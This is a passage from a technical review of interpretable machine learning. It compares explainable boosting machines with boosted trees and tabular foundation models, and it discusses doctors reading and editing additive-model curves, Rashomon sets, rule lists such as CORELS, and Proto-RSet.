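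EBMs compare better when all models use their default settings. XGBoost's expected win rate against an EBM is then only about 53%, and the EBM is slightly ahead in classification. LightGBM, rated 1,184, is just below the EBM. The exception is CatBoost, which is rated 1,361 and would beat the EBM on 73% of datasets.

Tuning and averaging raise LightGBM by 227 points and XGBoost by 150, but EBMs by only 63. A study that left out CatBoost could therefore find no gap with default settings but would find a clear one after tuning. Tuning and averaging probably help EBMs less because an EBM can only refine its curves and pairs, whereas a black box can use extra flexibility to fit larger interactions.

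The win rates are estimated from the whole ranking rather than counted from direct contests, and adding or updating models changes the ratings. In 2025, when the ranking had far fewer entries, tuned LightGBM was rated 1,532 and tuned EBMs 1,292. That gap implied an expected win rate of 80% for LightGBM, rather than 71%. The order of the models and the rough size of the gaps are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

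### How big are the differences?

An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that is better by 0.001 on every dataset gets the same rating as one that halves the error each time. To show the size of the gaps, the table gives some of Erickson and colleagues' 2025 results on single datasets, all for tuned models. A higher AUC is better. Error is root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, and lower is better.

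| Dataset | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan risk (credit-g) | AUC | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| Home equity credit | AUC | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.835 |
| Coupons for drivers | AUC | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| Health insurance costs | Error | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,519 |
| Concrete strength | Error | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
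| Airfoil noise | Error | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Protein structure | Error | 4.23 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

On credit-g, LightGBM's advantage of 0.009 means that it would correctly order about nine more out of 1,000 random pairs of one good and one bad borrower than the EBM would. On concrete strength, the EBM's error is about 4% higher than CatBoost's, a difference smaller than the usual variation between random splits of the data. Both datasets count as losses for the EBM, but few users would notice the difference.

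On the health insurance data, the EBM had the lowest error of the individual models that Erickson and colleagues tested. It also did slightly better than the boosted trees on the diabetes data and matched them on home equity credit.

On other datasets, the EBM does substantially worse than CatBoost. Its error is 25% higher on the protein data and 45% higher on airfoil noise. Tuning lowers the EBM's error on the protein data only from 4.24 to 4.23, while an untuned random forest gets 3.57. The forest's trees can combine many features, so the EBM probably misses interactions among three or more features, or important pairs that its search did not select.

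EBMs tend to do well in this table when the outcome concerns people's health or finances, and badly when it is a physical measurement. Exceptions include concrete strength, where the gap is small, and a driver's decision whether to accept a coupon, where it is large. On a survey of airline passengers, the EBM puts almost three times as many pairs in the wrong order as LightGBM does, although their AUCs are close (0.986 and 0.995).

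Knowing in advance which datasets have large gaps would be useful. Billa and colleagues tried something similar when they used properties such as size, noise and linearity to predict which of two interpretable methods would do better on a dataset. This worked reasonably well for regression but hardly at all for classification. Anyone choosing between an EBM and a black box for classification is therefore better off comparing both on their own data than relying on an average ranking.

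Erickson and colleagues also measure the size of the differences between models. For each dataset, they calculate the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, then average these percentages. For binary classification, the error is 1 minus the AUC. In the October 2026 ranking, the average is 20.6% for tuned EBMs, 17.1% for LightGBM, 16.7% for CatBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. A difference of 20.6% would mean, for example, that the EBM has an AUC of 0.80 and the best model has an AUC of 0.84.

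By this measure, EBMs are fairly close to boosted trees, and both are far behind the best foundation models. Replacing LightGBM with an EBM typically loses much less accuracy than using LightGBM instead of Kumo-Tabular. In regression, the gap between EBMs and boosted trees is wider, with a shortfall of 16.4% for EBMs and 10.2% for CatBoost.

### Can you still read an average of EBMs?

The tuned EBM in the ranking combines several configurations, each an average of eight models. For regression, the combined model is still additive, with one curve per feature.

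Averaging can increase the number of pairs, however, because each model's pairs are selected separately. If eight EBMs with 27 pairs each had no pairs in common, the average would have 216 pair tables. Real models would share many pairs, but a reader would probably still have more tables to study than with a single EBM. Erickson and colleagues choose configurations purely for accuracy, so nothing in their process keeps this number low.

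For classification, the average stays additive only if it is an average of log-odds. Suppose one model gives a patient log-odds of 0 and another gives log-odds of 4. The average log-odds is 2, which is a probability of 0.88. But the two models' probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, or log-odds of only 1.05. A model that averages probabilities, as many ensembles do, is therefore not an exact sum of curves on either the log-odds or the probability scale. An organisation that wants an exact scoring sheet should average the log-odds and check that the model is still accurate.

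Users can also avoid the problem by keeping only the best configuration. This lowers the EBM's rating from 1,254 to 1,220, which raises LightGBM's expected win rate from 71% to 75%. Users still have to average the eight copies of that configuration, but the copies share settings and should have more pairs in common.

### Tabular foundation models

XGBoost and EBMs learn from one table at a time. A tabular foundation model trains beforehand on a vast number of other tables. The user gives it rows with known outcomes and the rows to predict, and it fills in the missing outcomes without further training. This is why Kumo-Tabular can top the ranking with its default settings.

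Cheng and colleagues trained their own model, TabAbax, entirely on artificial tables. Their software makes each table in several steps:

1. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects.
2. It calculates each quantity in the diagram from its causes, using randomly chosen functions.
3. It turns some of the quantities into columns and one into the outcome.
4. It discards tables whose outcome can't be predicted from the columns.

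Training takes 550,000 steps, each with 64 tables. The network is given the outcomes for some rows in each table and predicts the rest, so it gradually learns to recognise many kinds of relationship from examples.

Foundation models for tables are black boxes that are harder to inspect than XGBoost. XGBoost produces a set of trees for each table, which an analyst can inspect or rewrite. A foundation model uses the same parameters for every table, and its prediction for one person depends on calculations that involve all the training rows. TabAbax has about 29 million parameters, and TabPFN-3.5, built by Prior Labs, has 220 million.

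Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that several such models make their final predictions using a simple method based on how similar the new row is to the training rows. That might eventually allow explanations such as "this applicant resembles these earlier applicants". But these models measure similarity in their latent space, so the explanations would have the same problem as those from prototype networks, which often match things that don't look alike to people.

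These models are improving quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model, reports that the model ranked first on TabArena in September 2026. In the October ranking, it was fourth, with a rating of 1,859. In the 2025 ranking, the best individual model was a neural network rated 1,569, 277 points ahead of the tuned EBM. By October 2026, the lead had grown to 703 points. Changes in the pool of models make these figures hard to compare exactly, but users clearly now lose more accuracy by choosing an EBM over the best available model.

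The advantage of foundation models is smaller on less tidy data. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes tests in which a model must make predictions for a later period or a new group, such as patients at a hospital that was not in the training data. The best foundation model leads tuned LightGBM by 279 points on BeyondArena, an expected win rate of 83%, compared with 547 points and 96% on TabArena. Prior Labs reports that ordinary neural networks, after tuning and averaging, still do better than TabPFN-3.5 on new groups, later periods and the largest tables.

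Cheng and colleagues' tables for BeyondArena cover 41 methods, but EBMs are not among them. The benchmark would be a good test of EBMs, because a hospital or bank will usually apply a model to people who arrive after the training data ends. Billa and colleagues' test with missing outcomes is not a substitute, because it includes no black-box models and creates the change between training and test data artificially.

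### Curves that depend on conditions

One response to the accuracy gap is to make additive models more flexible. Locally additive models, from February 2026, let a feature's curve depend on conditions. In Friedman's bicycle example, the hour could have one curve for working days and another for non-working days. For any given day, the prediction is still a sum of one curve per feature.

Two curves side by side are easier to read than a coloured table, but an EBM can represent the same relationship in this example by storing both curves in its table for hour and working day. A locally additive model is more flexible than an EBM only when a condition involves at least two other features, as with an hour curve for warm working days. It can then capture interactions among three features, such as the one in Friedman's simulated data, where a third feature reverses the interaction between the other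 two.

The extra flexibility means more to read. If a feature's curve depends on three yes-or-no conditions, it can have up to eight versions, so a model with ten such features could have up to 80 curves. To understand a single prediction, a person would need to check which conditions applied and then read only ten curves.

This approach is most promising for data like the protein measurements, where an EBM appears to miss interactions that deeper trees find. It has less room to improve results where EBMs already match boosted trees, as on home equity credit. The October ranking has no entry named "locally additive models", so it provides no estimate of how much of the gap they could close.

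### Explaining the black box instead

Another response is to use the more accurate black box and explain it afterwards, which Selbæk and Hammer's September 2026 study supports. Their black boxes had a slightly higher average AUC than their additive model (0.917 against 0.900), and they found that people who use a black box with post-hoc explanations lose little of what the additive model would have shown them.

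That finding weakens the case for additive models when the aim is a general picture of which features matter and in which direction. A researcher exploring a dataset may be satisfied with SHAP curves that account for about 80% of the variance in the black box's output. If the black box is also more accurate than the additive model, its curves may describe the real relationships better.

But the interactions these curves leave out are probably a major reason the black box is more accurate. If so, the curves show roughly what an additive model would have learned anyway, and the extra accuracy comes from interactions the reader can't see. An EBM with pairs would show at least some of those interactions exactly.

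The 80% figure is also an average, so we can infer little from it about any one person. This matters more to someone who wants to challenge a decision than to an analyst who wants an overview.

The study doesn't show how the comparison would turn out with the best black box for each dataset instead of an average one. A foundation model might be even more accurate, but if it relied more on interactions between features, single-feature curves would explain less of its output.

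A doctor who finds an implausible dip in an EBM's curve can change the model's predictions by editing the curve. Editing a SHAP curve has no effect on the black box, which would need to be retrained or corrected in another way.

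## Can experts read and correct an additive model's curves?

A doctor can correct a curve only after noticing that something is wrong with it. The best-known example goes back to a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

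Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit could send home patients whose low death rate depended on being admitted.

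The project's researchers knew ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural network, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. It had also learned the asthma effect, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

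### The asthma curve

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's datasets, using the algorithm that EBMs now implement. The dataset records 46 features, such as age, heart rate and X-ray findings, for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and used them to make predictions for the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
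|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the additive models were at least as accurate as the black boxes. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they were about as accurate as the additive model with pairs. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) later got a similar result with newer software in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, where an EBM had an AUC of 0.853 and XGBoost had 0.848.

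The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its graph for asthma showed this. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to correct it. A user can set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma has no direct effect on the prediction, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged.

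The paper doesn't report an AUC for the corrected model, and it couldn't have shown whether the correction was right by reporting one. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so deleting the pattern would probably make the predictions for them slightly less accurate.

In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, a pattern the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

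The asthma case is good evidence that readable curves can bring a dangerous pattern to a doctor's attention. It is weaker evidence for additive models in particular, since rules and logistic regression had already exposed the asthma effect and the researchers knew to look for it. The effect was also easy to spot because any doctor would expect asthma to make pneumonia worse. A doctor would probably miss an equally misleading curve that matched their expectations. The data also can't show what the corrected term's value should be, because they contain little information about what happens to people with asthma who stay at home.

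### When two features share an effect

Suppose that a hospital takes every patient's temperature with two thermometers, A and B, which disagree about fever in only 20 of 10,000 patients. Three additive models could give fever these contributions to the log-odds of dying:

| | Fever on A | Fever on B | Total if both show fever | Total if only A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
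| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The models make identical predictions for 9,980 patients, so their measured accuracy is almost the same. Yet someone reading Model 3 would conclude that a fever on thermometer B is a good sign. Correcting this apparent error by setting B's contribution to zero would make the model's predictions worse. If the starting log-odds are −2.2, the change would raise the predicted risk for a patient with a fever on both thermometers from 17% to 23%.

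EBMs train in small steps, which push them towards Model 2. This avoids contradictory signs, but each curve then shows only half the effect, so a reader who ranks features by importance may put fever too low. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a model of deaths in intensive care. The model had one curve for a patient's total score on a consciousness scale and others for the scores that make up the total, so doctors had to interpret all of these curves together.

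A greedy algorithm, which always picks the most useful feature next, behaves more like Model 1. Chang and colleagues built a greedy version of the EBM and trained it and the ordinary EBM on the Broward County arrest data. The two models' AUCs were almost the same (0.745 and 0.743), but the ordinary EBM showed a clear effect of race and the greedy one showed little or none. The flat curve doesn't prove that race is irrelevant, because correlated features can carry the same information. Current EBM software also takes greedy steps, so it may spread effects less evenly than the ordinary EBM they tested.

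Tuning can also hide an effect from someone reading the curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) used an EBM to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then searched for settings that also reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. The importance of sex fell from 0.437 to 0.140 and its rank from fourth to tenth, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. Features such as occupation can partly stand in for sex, so a smaller curve for sex does not by itself mean that the model treats men and women more equally.

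### Equally accurate models with different curves

The choice of algorithm affects the curves even without duplicate features. Chang and colleagues compared nine additive methods on ten datasets. The four best had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, level with XGBoost trees of depth 3. These four included EBMs, splines (which produce smooth curves) and FLAM (which penalises jumps and so tends to produce flat lines). In the FLAM model of the Broward County data, a defendant's length of stay in jail had no effect on the predicted risk of another arrest, while in the spline model the risk rose steeply with length of stay.

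In data from intensive care, the EBM's risk curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which lowers their risk. Splines and FLAM missed the dips. The EBM's curve for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood also dropped sharply at exactly 332. Healthier patients often don't have this test, and someone had filled in their missing values with the average, 332. The spline model couldn't fit so narrow a drop, so its curve bent between 300 and 600.

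These examples favour trees, but trees can also produce such details where none exist. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A dip at a round number is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that treatment caused the dip.

An EBM's error bars can't show whether a curve is right either, because they reflect only the variation among copies trained with the same algorithm. Another algorithm's curve may lie well outside them. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a biology tool built on EBMs, recommends finding where a curve changes and then checking how many cases support the change. This helps readers avoid reading too much into a handful of cases, but it doesn't rule out a shared effect or a quirk of the algorithm.

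### Predictions and causes

A curve shows how the prediction differs between people with different values of a feature, not what would happen if someone changed that value. If the dip above 175 comes from treatment, a patient at 176 may have a lower predicted risk than one at 174, but raising the second patient's blood pressure would not help.

Caruana and colleagues give a less obvious example from a model of hospital readmission. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. Many of them were dialysis patients, who receive regular care once or twice a week, so scheduling more visits for other patients might not lower their risk. The pneumonia model's curve for age is harder to explain. It jumps at 67, which could reflect retirement, a change of insurance, a correlated feature, something the hospitals didn't measure, or chance.

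Whether the asthma curve is an error depends on how the hospital uses the model. The curve is right for forecasting deaths among patients who will receive the usual care, and deleting it would make the forecast worse. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to a patient without that care, which requires a different curve. A reader cannot tell from the model's graphs or its AUC which use the model suits.

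### What readers get right

Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether doctors could check an additive model before a hospital used it. Twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster watched a ten-minute video and then studied eight graphs from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Four were curves for single features and four were heat maps for pairs of features. Half of each type contradicted medical knowledge.

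The doctors read individual values correctly 91% of the time. They also judged whether statements about each graph were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They judged 83% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Specialists scored 89% and junior doctors 78%. The typical doctor felt "certain" of understanding the graphs despite these errors.

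The doctors then decided which graphs the model should keep, but their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues think some doctors kept doubtful graphs and planned to treat the output with caution, while others kept only what matched their medical knowledge. So the corrected model would depend heavily on which doctor reviewed it. The doctors complained most often about risks that fluctuate with small changes in a feature and about heat maps with only faint patterns.

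Their scores for curves and heat maps were similar, but each question concerned a single graph. Predicting how an EBM's output will change is harder, because one feature's effect can be spread over several graphs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with an EBM that predicts bicycle rentals, in which the hour appears in one curve and seven heat maps. Moving from 8 a.m. to 10 a.m. on a working day usually lowers the EBM's prediction by 257 to 430 rentals, depending on the other features. The drop is always 353 on a locally additive model's working-day curve.

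In the paper's user study, 25 people, about half of them advanced or expert in machine learning, answered questions about such changes. They were right 54% of the time with the locally additive model and 34% with the EBM-style graphs. When asked how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, they scored 40% and 12%, respectively. Even the advanced and expert participants scored only 31% with the heat maps. But everyone saw the locally additive model first and practised on a similar one, which may have exaggerated the difference. The locally additive models have simpler graphs but are often less accurate. On 24 datasets, EBMs with pairs did clearly better than they did on 11 and clearly worse on one.

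### Editing in practice

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit a model's curves on screen. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, make it monotone or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the people the edit affects, and shows which other characteristics those people share. It also records every edit and lets the user undo it.

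A doctor on the team used it on a model, trained on the records of 26,564 children, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's risk curve for temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors first wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk. The doctor also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many such readings are probably errors. With both edits, the doctor accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. Wang and colleagues note that they might instead edit a model for prostate cancer screening to reduce false alarms, because false alarms do more harm there.

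They also edited the pneumonia model, deleting the effect of asthma and changing the age curve, which had given patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. Raising these patients' risk to that of slightly younger ones reduced accuracy by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients in the sample. But the edit affected only 28 people, so those two were 7% of them. A harmful edit to such a small group would also barely change the overall accuracy.

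Seven data scientists then tried the program on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. All gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but Wang and colleagues had recruited them through the EBM software's online forum, so they were probably inclined to like it. They disagreed about what to change. The model gave slightly lower scores to people with almost no debt, and five participants thought this made sense because such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

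Editing may be easier to justify where established theory predicts a curve's shape. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) adjusts the curves of an EBM that predicts lateral spread, the sideways movement of the ground in an earthquake. It adjusts them after training, and only for features whose physical effect engineers understand.

Evidence from real use is thin. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model, but this was only a plan. Their interviews show that people edit models at work. One participant had software that automatically smooths curves and makes them monotone, and said this had improved accuracy in deployment. Two others remove strange patterns because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants. Removing them makes the explanations easier to accept, but it can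 also remove a real relationship. None of these studies measured whether an edited model led to better decisions.

### How many graphs can a person check?

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which an expert with some patience could review in an afternoon. If there are fewer than about 50 graphs, Caruana and colleagues recommend showing them all in an order that experts find familiar. When there are many more, they suggest sorting them by importance, since a few terms usually matter much more than the rest.

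The readmission model has 4,456 terms. For a single patient, usually fewer than 100 of these matter, and the top six give a doctor some idea of why the risk is high. But finding another error like the asthma curve requires someone to inspect the whole model, because a doctor who reads only the main reasons for each prediction is unlikely to notice it. The asthma error lowered the predicted risk, so it would not appear among the reasons for a high score, and the patients it endangered would look unremarkable.

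Hegselmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy an additive model loses when it is made small enough for doctors to inspect. With all 714 available features, their model had an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.870 for the best neural network on the same task, but it was too large for anyone to check. The researchers cut it to 34 curves and 34 heat maps so that doctors could review it in a reasonable time. Its AUC fell to 0.850, about the same as logistic regression with all the features (0.848). Even then, each doctor in the study saw only eight of the 68 graphs.

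## Why would an accurate interpretable model exist, and when might none exist?

The pneumonia model was as accurate as the black boxes, but the intensive-care model lost accuracy when its designers made it small enough for doctors to check. Searching for a simple, accurate model can take a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance whether one is likely to exist. Rudin and her colleagues at Duke think this depends on how many different models predict almost equally well.

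### Counting the nearly best models

Breiman pointed out in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea measurable. They start with a class of models F, such as all decision trees of a given depth, and a margin θ. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose training error is within θ of the lowest:

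R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

Here L(f) is the training error of model f, and f* is the model with the lowest error.

Suppose a hospital predicts complications from two facts: whether a patient is over 60 and whether they have high blood pressure. These facts divide 100 patients into four groups:

| Group | Complication | No complication |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 22 |
| High blood pressure only | 10 | 15 |
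| Over 60 only | 12 | 13 |
| Both | 20 | 5 |

A model predicts yes or no for each group, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible models. The best one predicts a complication only for patients with both characteristics and makes 30 errors. Changing its prediction for a group adds 19, 5, 1 or 15 errors, in the order of the table. Combining these changes in every possible way gives the errors of all 16 models:

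| Margin (percentage points) | Models in the set | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6% |
| 1 | 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 3 | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 25% |
| 20 | 9 | 56% |
| 40 | 16 | 100% |

At a margin of 1 point, the set includes a simpler model that uses only whether the patient is over 60. At 5 points, it also includes one that uses only blood pressure.

The last column is the Rashomon ratio. If a class has infinitely many models, the ratio uses volume instead of a count. For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid and its volume has an exact formula. For deep trees, Semenova and colleagues estimate the ratio by sampling. Redundant features can distort the ratio, whether it uses counts or volumes. A linear model that contains age in both years and days, for example, can divide the weight between them in infinitely many ways without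 changing any prediction. The pattern Rashomon ratio avoids this by counting distinct sets of predictions instead of distinct models.

### From many good models to a simple one

If good models are common in a complex class, and simple models are scattered throughout that class, some simple model is probably good. Suppose, as a simplification, that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the same chance requires a sample of 5,156.

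Real simple models are not a random selection, so the main theorem relies on two other conditions. First, the loss must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly. Second, every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within a small distance δ. If the set can hold B separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least B simple models are nearly as good as the best model.

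The second condition is demanding. In its support, Semenova and colleagues cite a result about approximating a smooth function of d features with N constant pieces, like the leaves of a tree. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−1/d</sup>, so halving it takes 2<sup>d</sup> times as many pieces, or about a million times as many for 20 features. A tree with that many leaves may count as simple in the theorem, but nobody could read it. This is a worst case, and many real outcomes depend mainly on a few features. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee a model small enough to read, and its conditions are usually hard to check.

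Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for the predicted pattern in 38 datasets. They ran five algorithms on each, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and estimated the Rashomon ratio among trees of depth 7 with a margin of 5 points. Whenever the ratio was large, the algorithms' accuracies were within about 5 points of one another. This suggests that running several standard algorithms is a quick test of whether to search for a simple model, which may be worthwhile if they perform about equally well. The test isn't conclusive, because the algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios. A 5-point range is also wide compared with many of the gaps between EBMs and black boxes.

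### Why noisy outcomes may favour simple models

An outcome is noisy if people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two defendants with the same age and criminal history may differ because one of them finds a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that such noise leads to simpler models in four steps:

1. **Noise makes errors more variable.** If each yes-or-no outcome flips with probability ρ, a model's error rises from e to e + ρ(1 − 2e). With ρ = 0.2, an error of 10% becomes 26%, and the variance of the error on a single case, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
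2. **Training error becomes a worse guide.** The difference between a good model's error on new cases and its training error is, with high probability, at most 2c/(3n) + √(2σ²c/n). Here n is the number of training cases, σ² is the largest variance among the good models, and c grows with the logarithm of their number.
3. **The analyst simplifies.** An analyst who sees this difference in validation tests chooses a simpler class. In simulations on four datasets, the best depth for a single tree fell as noise increased. The best number of trees in a boosted ensemble fell too.
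4. **Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class.** On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was higher for shallow trees than for deep ones, and for linear models with fewer features.

The analyst then has a simple class in which a large share of the models are good, and some of those may be simpler still. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) emphasises that this can happen even when a complex process generated the data, because noise makes it easy for a complex model to overfit.

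Noise also brings models closer together directly, because flipping each outcome with probability ρ multiplies the expected difference between two models' errors by 1 − 2ρ. In the hospital example, with ρ = 0.2, the extra errors of 19, 5, 1 and 15 become 11.4, 3, 0.6 and 9 on average, so the number of models within 10 points of the best rises from four to six. Semenova and colleagues found the same tendency when they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the near-optimal trees.

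Noise reduces the advantage of complex models without making simple ones better. More data can restore some of that advantage, since quadrupling n halves the main term in the second step. The third step isn't inevitable, because an analyst can instead reduce variance by averaging many trees, as a random forest does. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, not tight mathematical bounds.

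### Arrests and home loans

The three-rule list that predicts arrests is the best-known example supporting the argument. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, the algorithm that found it. CORELS scores each list by its training error plus a penalty for length. For each unfinished list, it calculates a limit on how good any completed version could be, and discards the list and all its extensions if that limit is worse than the best score so far. It usually found the best list within seconds and proved within about ten minutes that no better one could be built from the available rules.

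On the Broward County data, CORELS rule lists predicted 66.5% of outcomes correctly and COMPAS 66.0%, averaged over ten test samples. The lists were also about as accurate as random forests, so they didn't match COMPAS merely because COMPAS was weak. All these models were wrong about roughly a third of defendants, which fits the idea that simple models do well when outcomes are noisy.

A second case comes from the American credit-scoring company FICO, which held a public competition for explainable models in 2018. Entrants received about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 features each, and had to predict whether each applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. They also had to explain the whole model and its individual predictions.

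First prize went to a model from IBM with two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that the model's accuracy was 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, a difference of about 20 errors per 1,000 applicants. As part of the evaluation, data scientists saw each entry's explanations and tried to predict its output, which favored models that people can work through themselves.

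Rudin's team lost less accuracy with a larger model, which won a separate award. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) report an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806 for this model. It uses a step function to convert each feature's value into points. For example, an applicant whose external risk estimate is below 64 gets 1.799 points towards the risk of default, and one with an estimate of 81 or more gets −1.094. Constraints keep the step function monotone for features whose direction of effect is known. The model adds the points within groups of related features, then combines the groups' scores.

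The team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), remarks that most algorithms perform almost equally well when every feature is meaningful in itself. Hoadley had seen something similar at the same company years earlier. According to Rudin, all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test data. These are good examples of the Rashomon effect, but arrests and loan defaults are noisy outcomes, so we can infer little from these examples about other kinds of problem.

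### Choosing among prototype networks

Having many good models also helps when a user objects to part of one. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, use this to let people reject ProtoPNet's prototypes without retraining the network. Computing such a network's full Rashomon set isn't feasible, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and looks for alternative last layers.

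It also removes every weight between a prototype and another class. A network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes then has 2,000 weights in its last layer instead of 400,000. Proto-RSet finds the best weights, w*, and approximates the loss near them by a quadratic function:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½(w − w*)<sup>T</sup>H(w − w*)

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. The weight vectors whose approximate loss is below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around w*.

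Rejecting a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which cuts the ellipsoid with a plane. Their intersection is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can then reject another prototype. The remaining weights adjust to compensate, and in one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no last layer can omit that prototype and stay within the limit, and the software warns the user. If the user's demands rule out every model, the software can add random training patches as new prototypes and recalculate the set.

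Donnelly and colleagues tested this on a network that had learned from altered bird photographs. For 100 of the 200 species, they had added a coloured square to the training images, with a different colour for each species. Thirty-one online participants removed the prototypes that focused on the squares, about 81 each on average. The table compares four ways of carrying out the participants' choices:

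| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |

ProtoPDebug's accuracy varied widely around its average (a standard deviation of 10.4 points), and some of its networks were much less accurate. Retraining the last layer worked almost as well as Proto-RSet, but it only penalised the rejected prototypes, so they could keep some influence. Coloured squares are also unusually easy to spot.

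A test on photographs of skin lesions was more realistic. The network had 21 distinct prototypes, and Donnelly and colleagues judged that ten of them either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of the ten raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet produced a warning against removing the tenth, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when the researchers removed it anyway. The warning was useful, but the user had to keep a prototype that seemed medically irrelevant to preserve accuracy, because no choice of last layer could make up for its loss with the backbone and the other prototypes fixed.

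### Finding the model and paying for it

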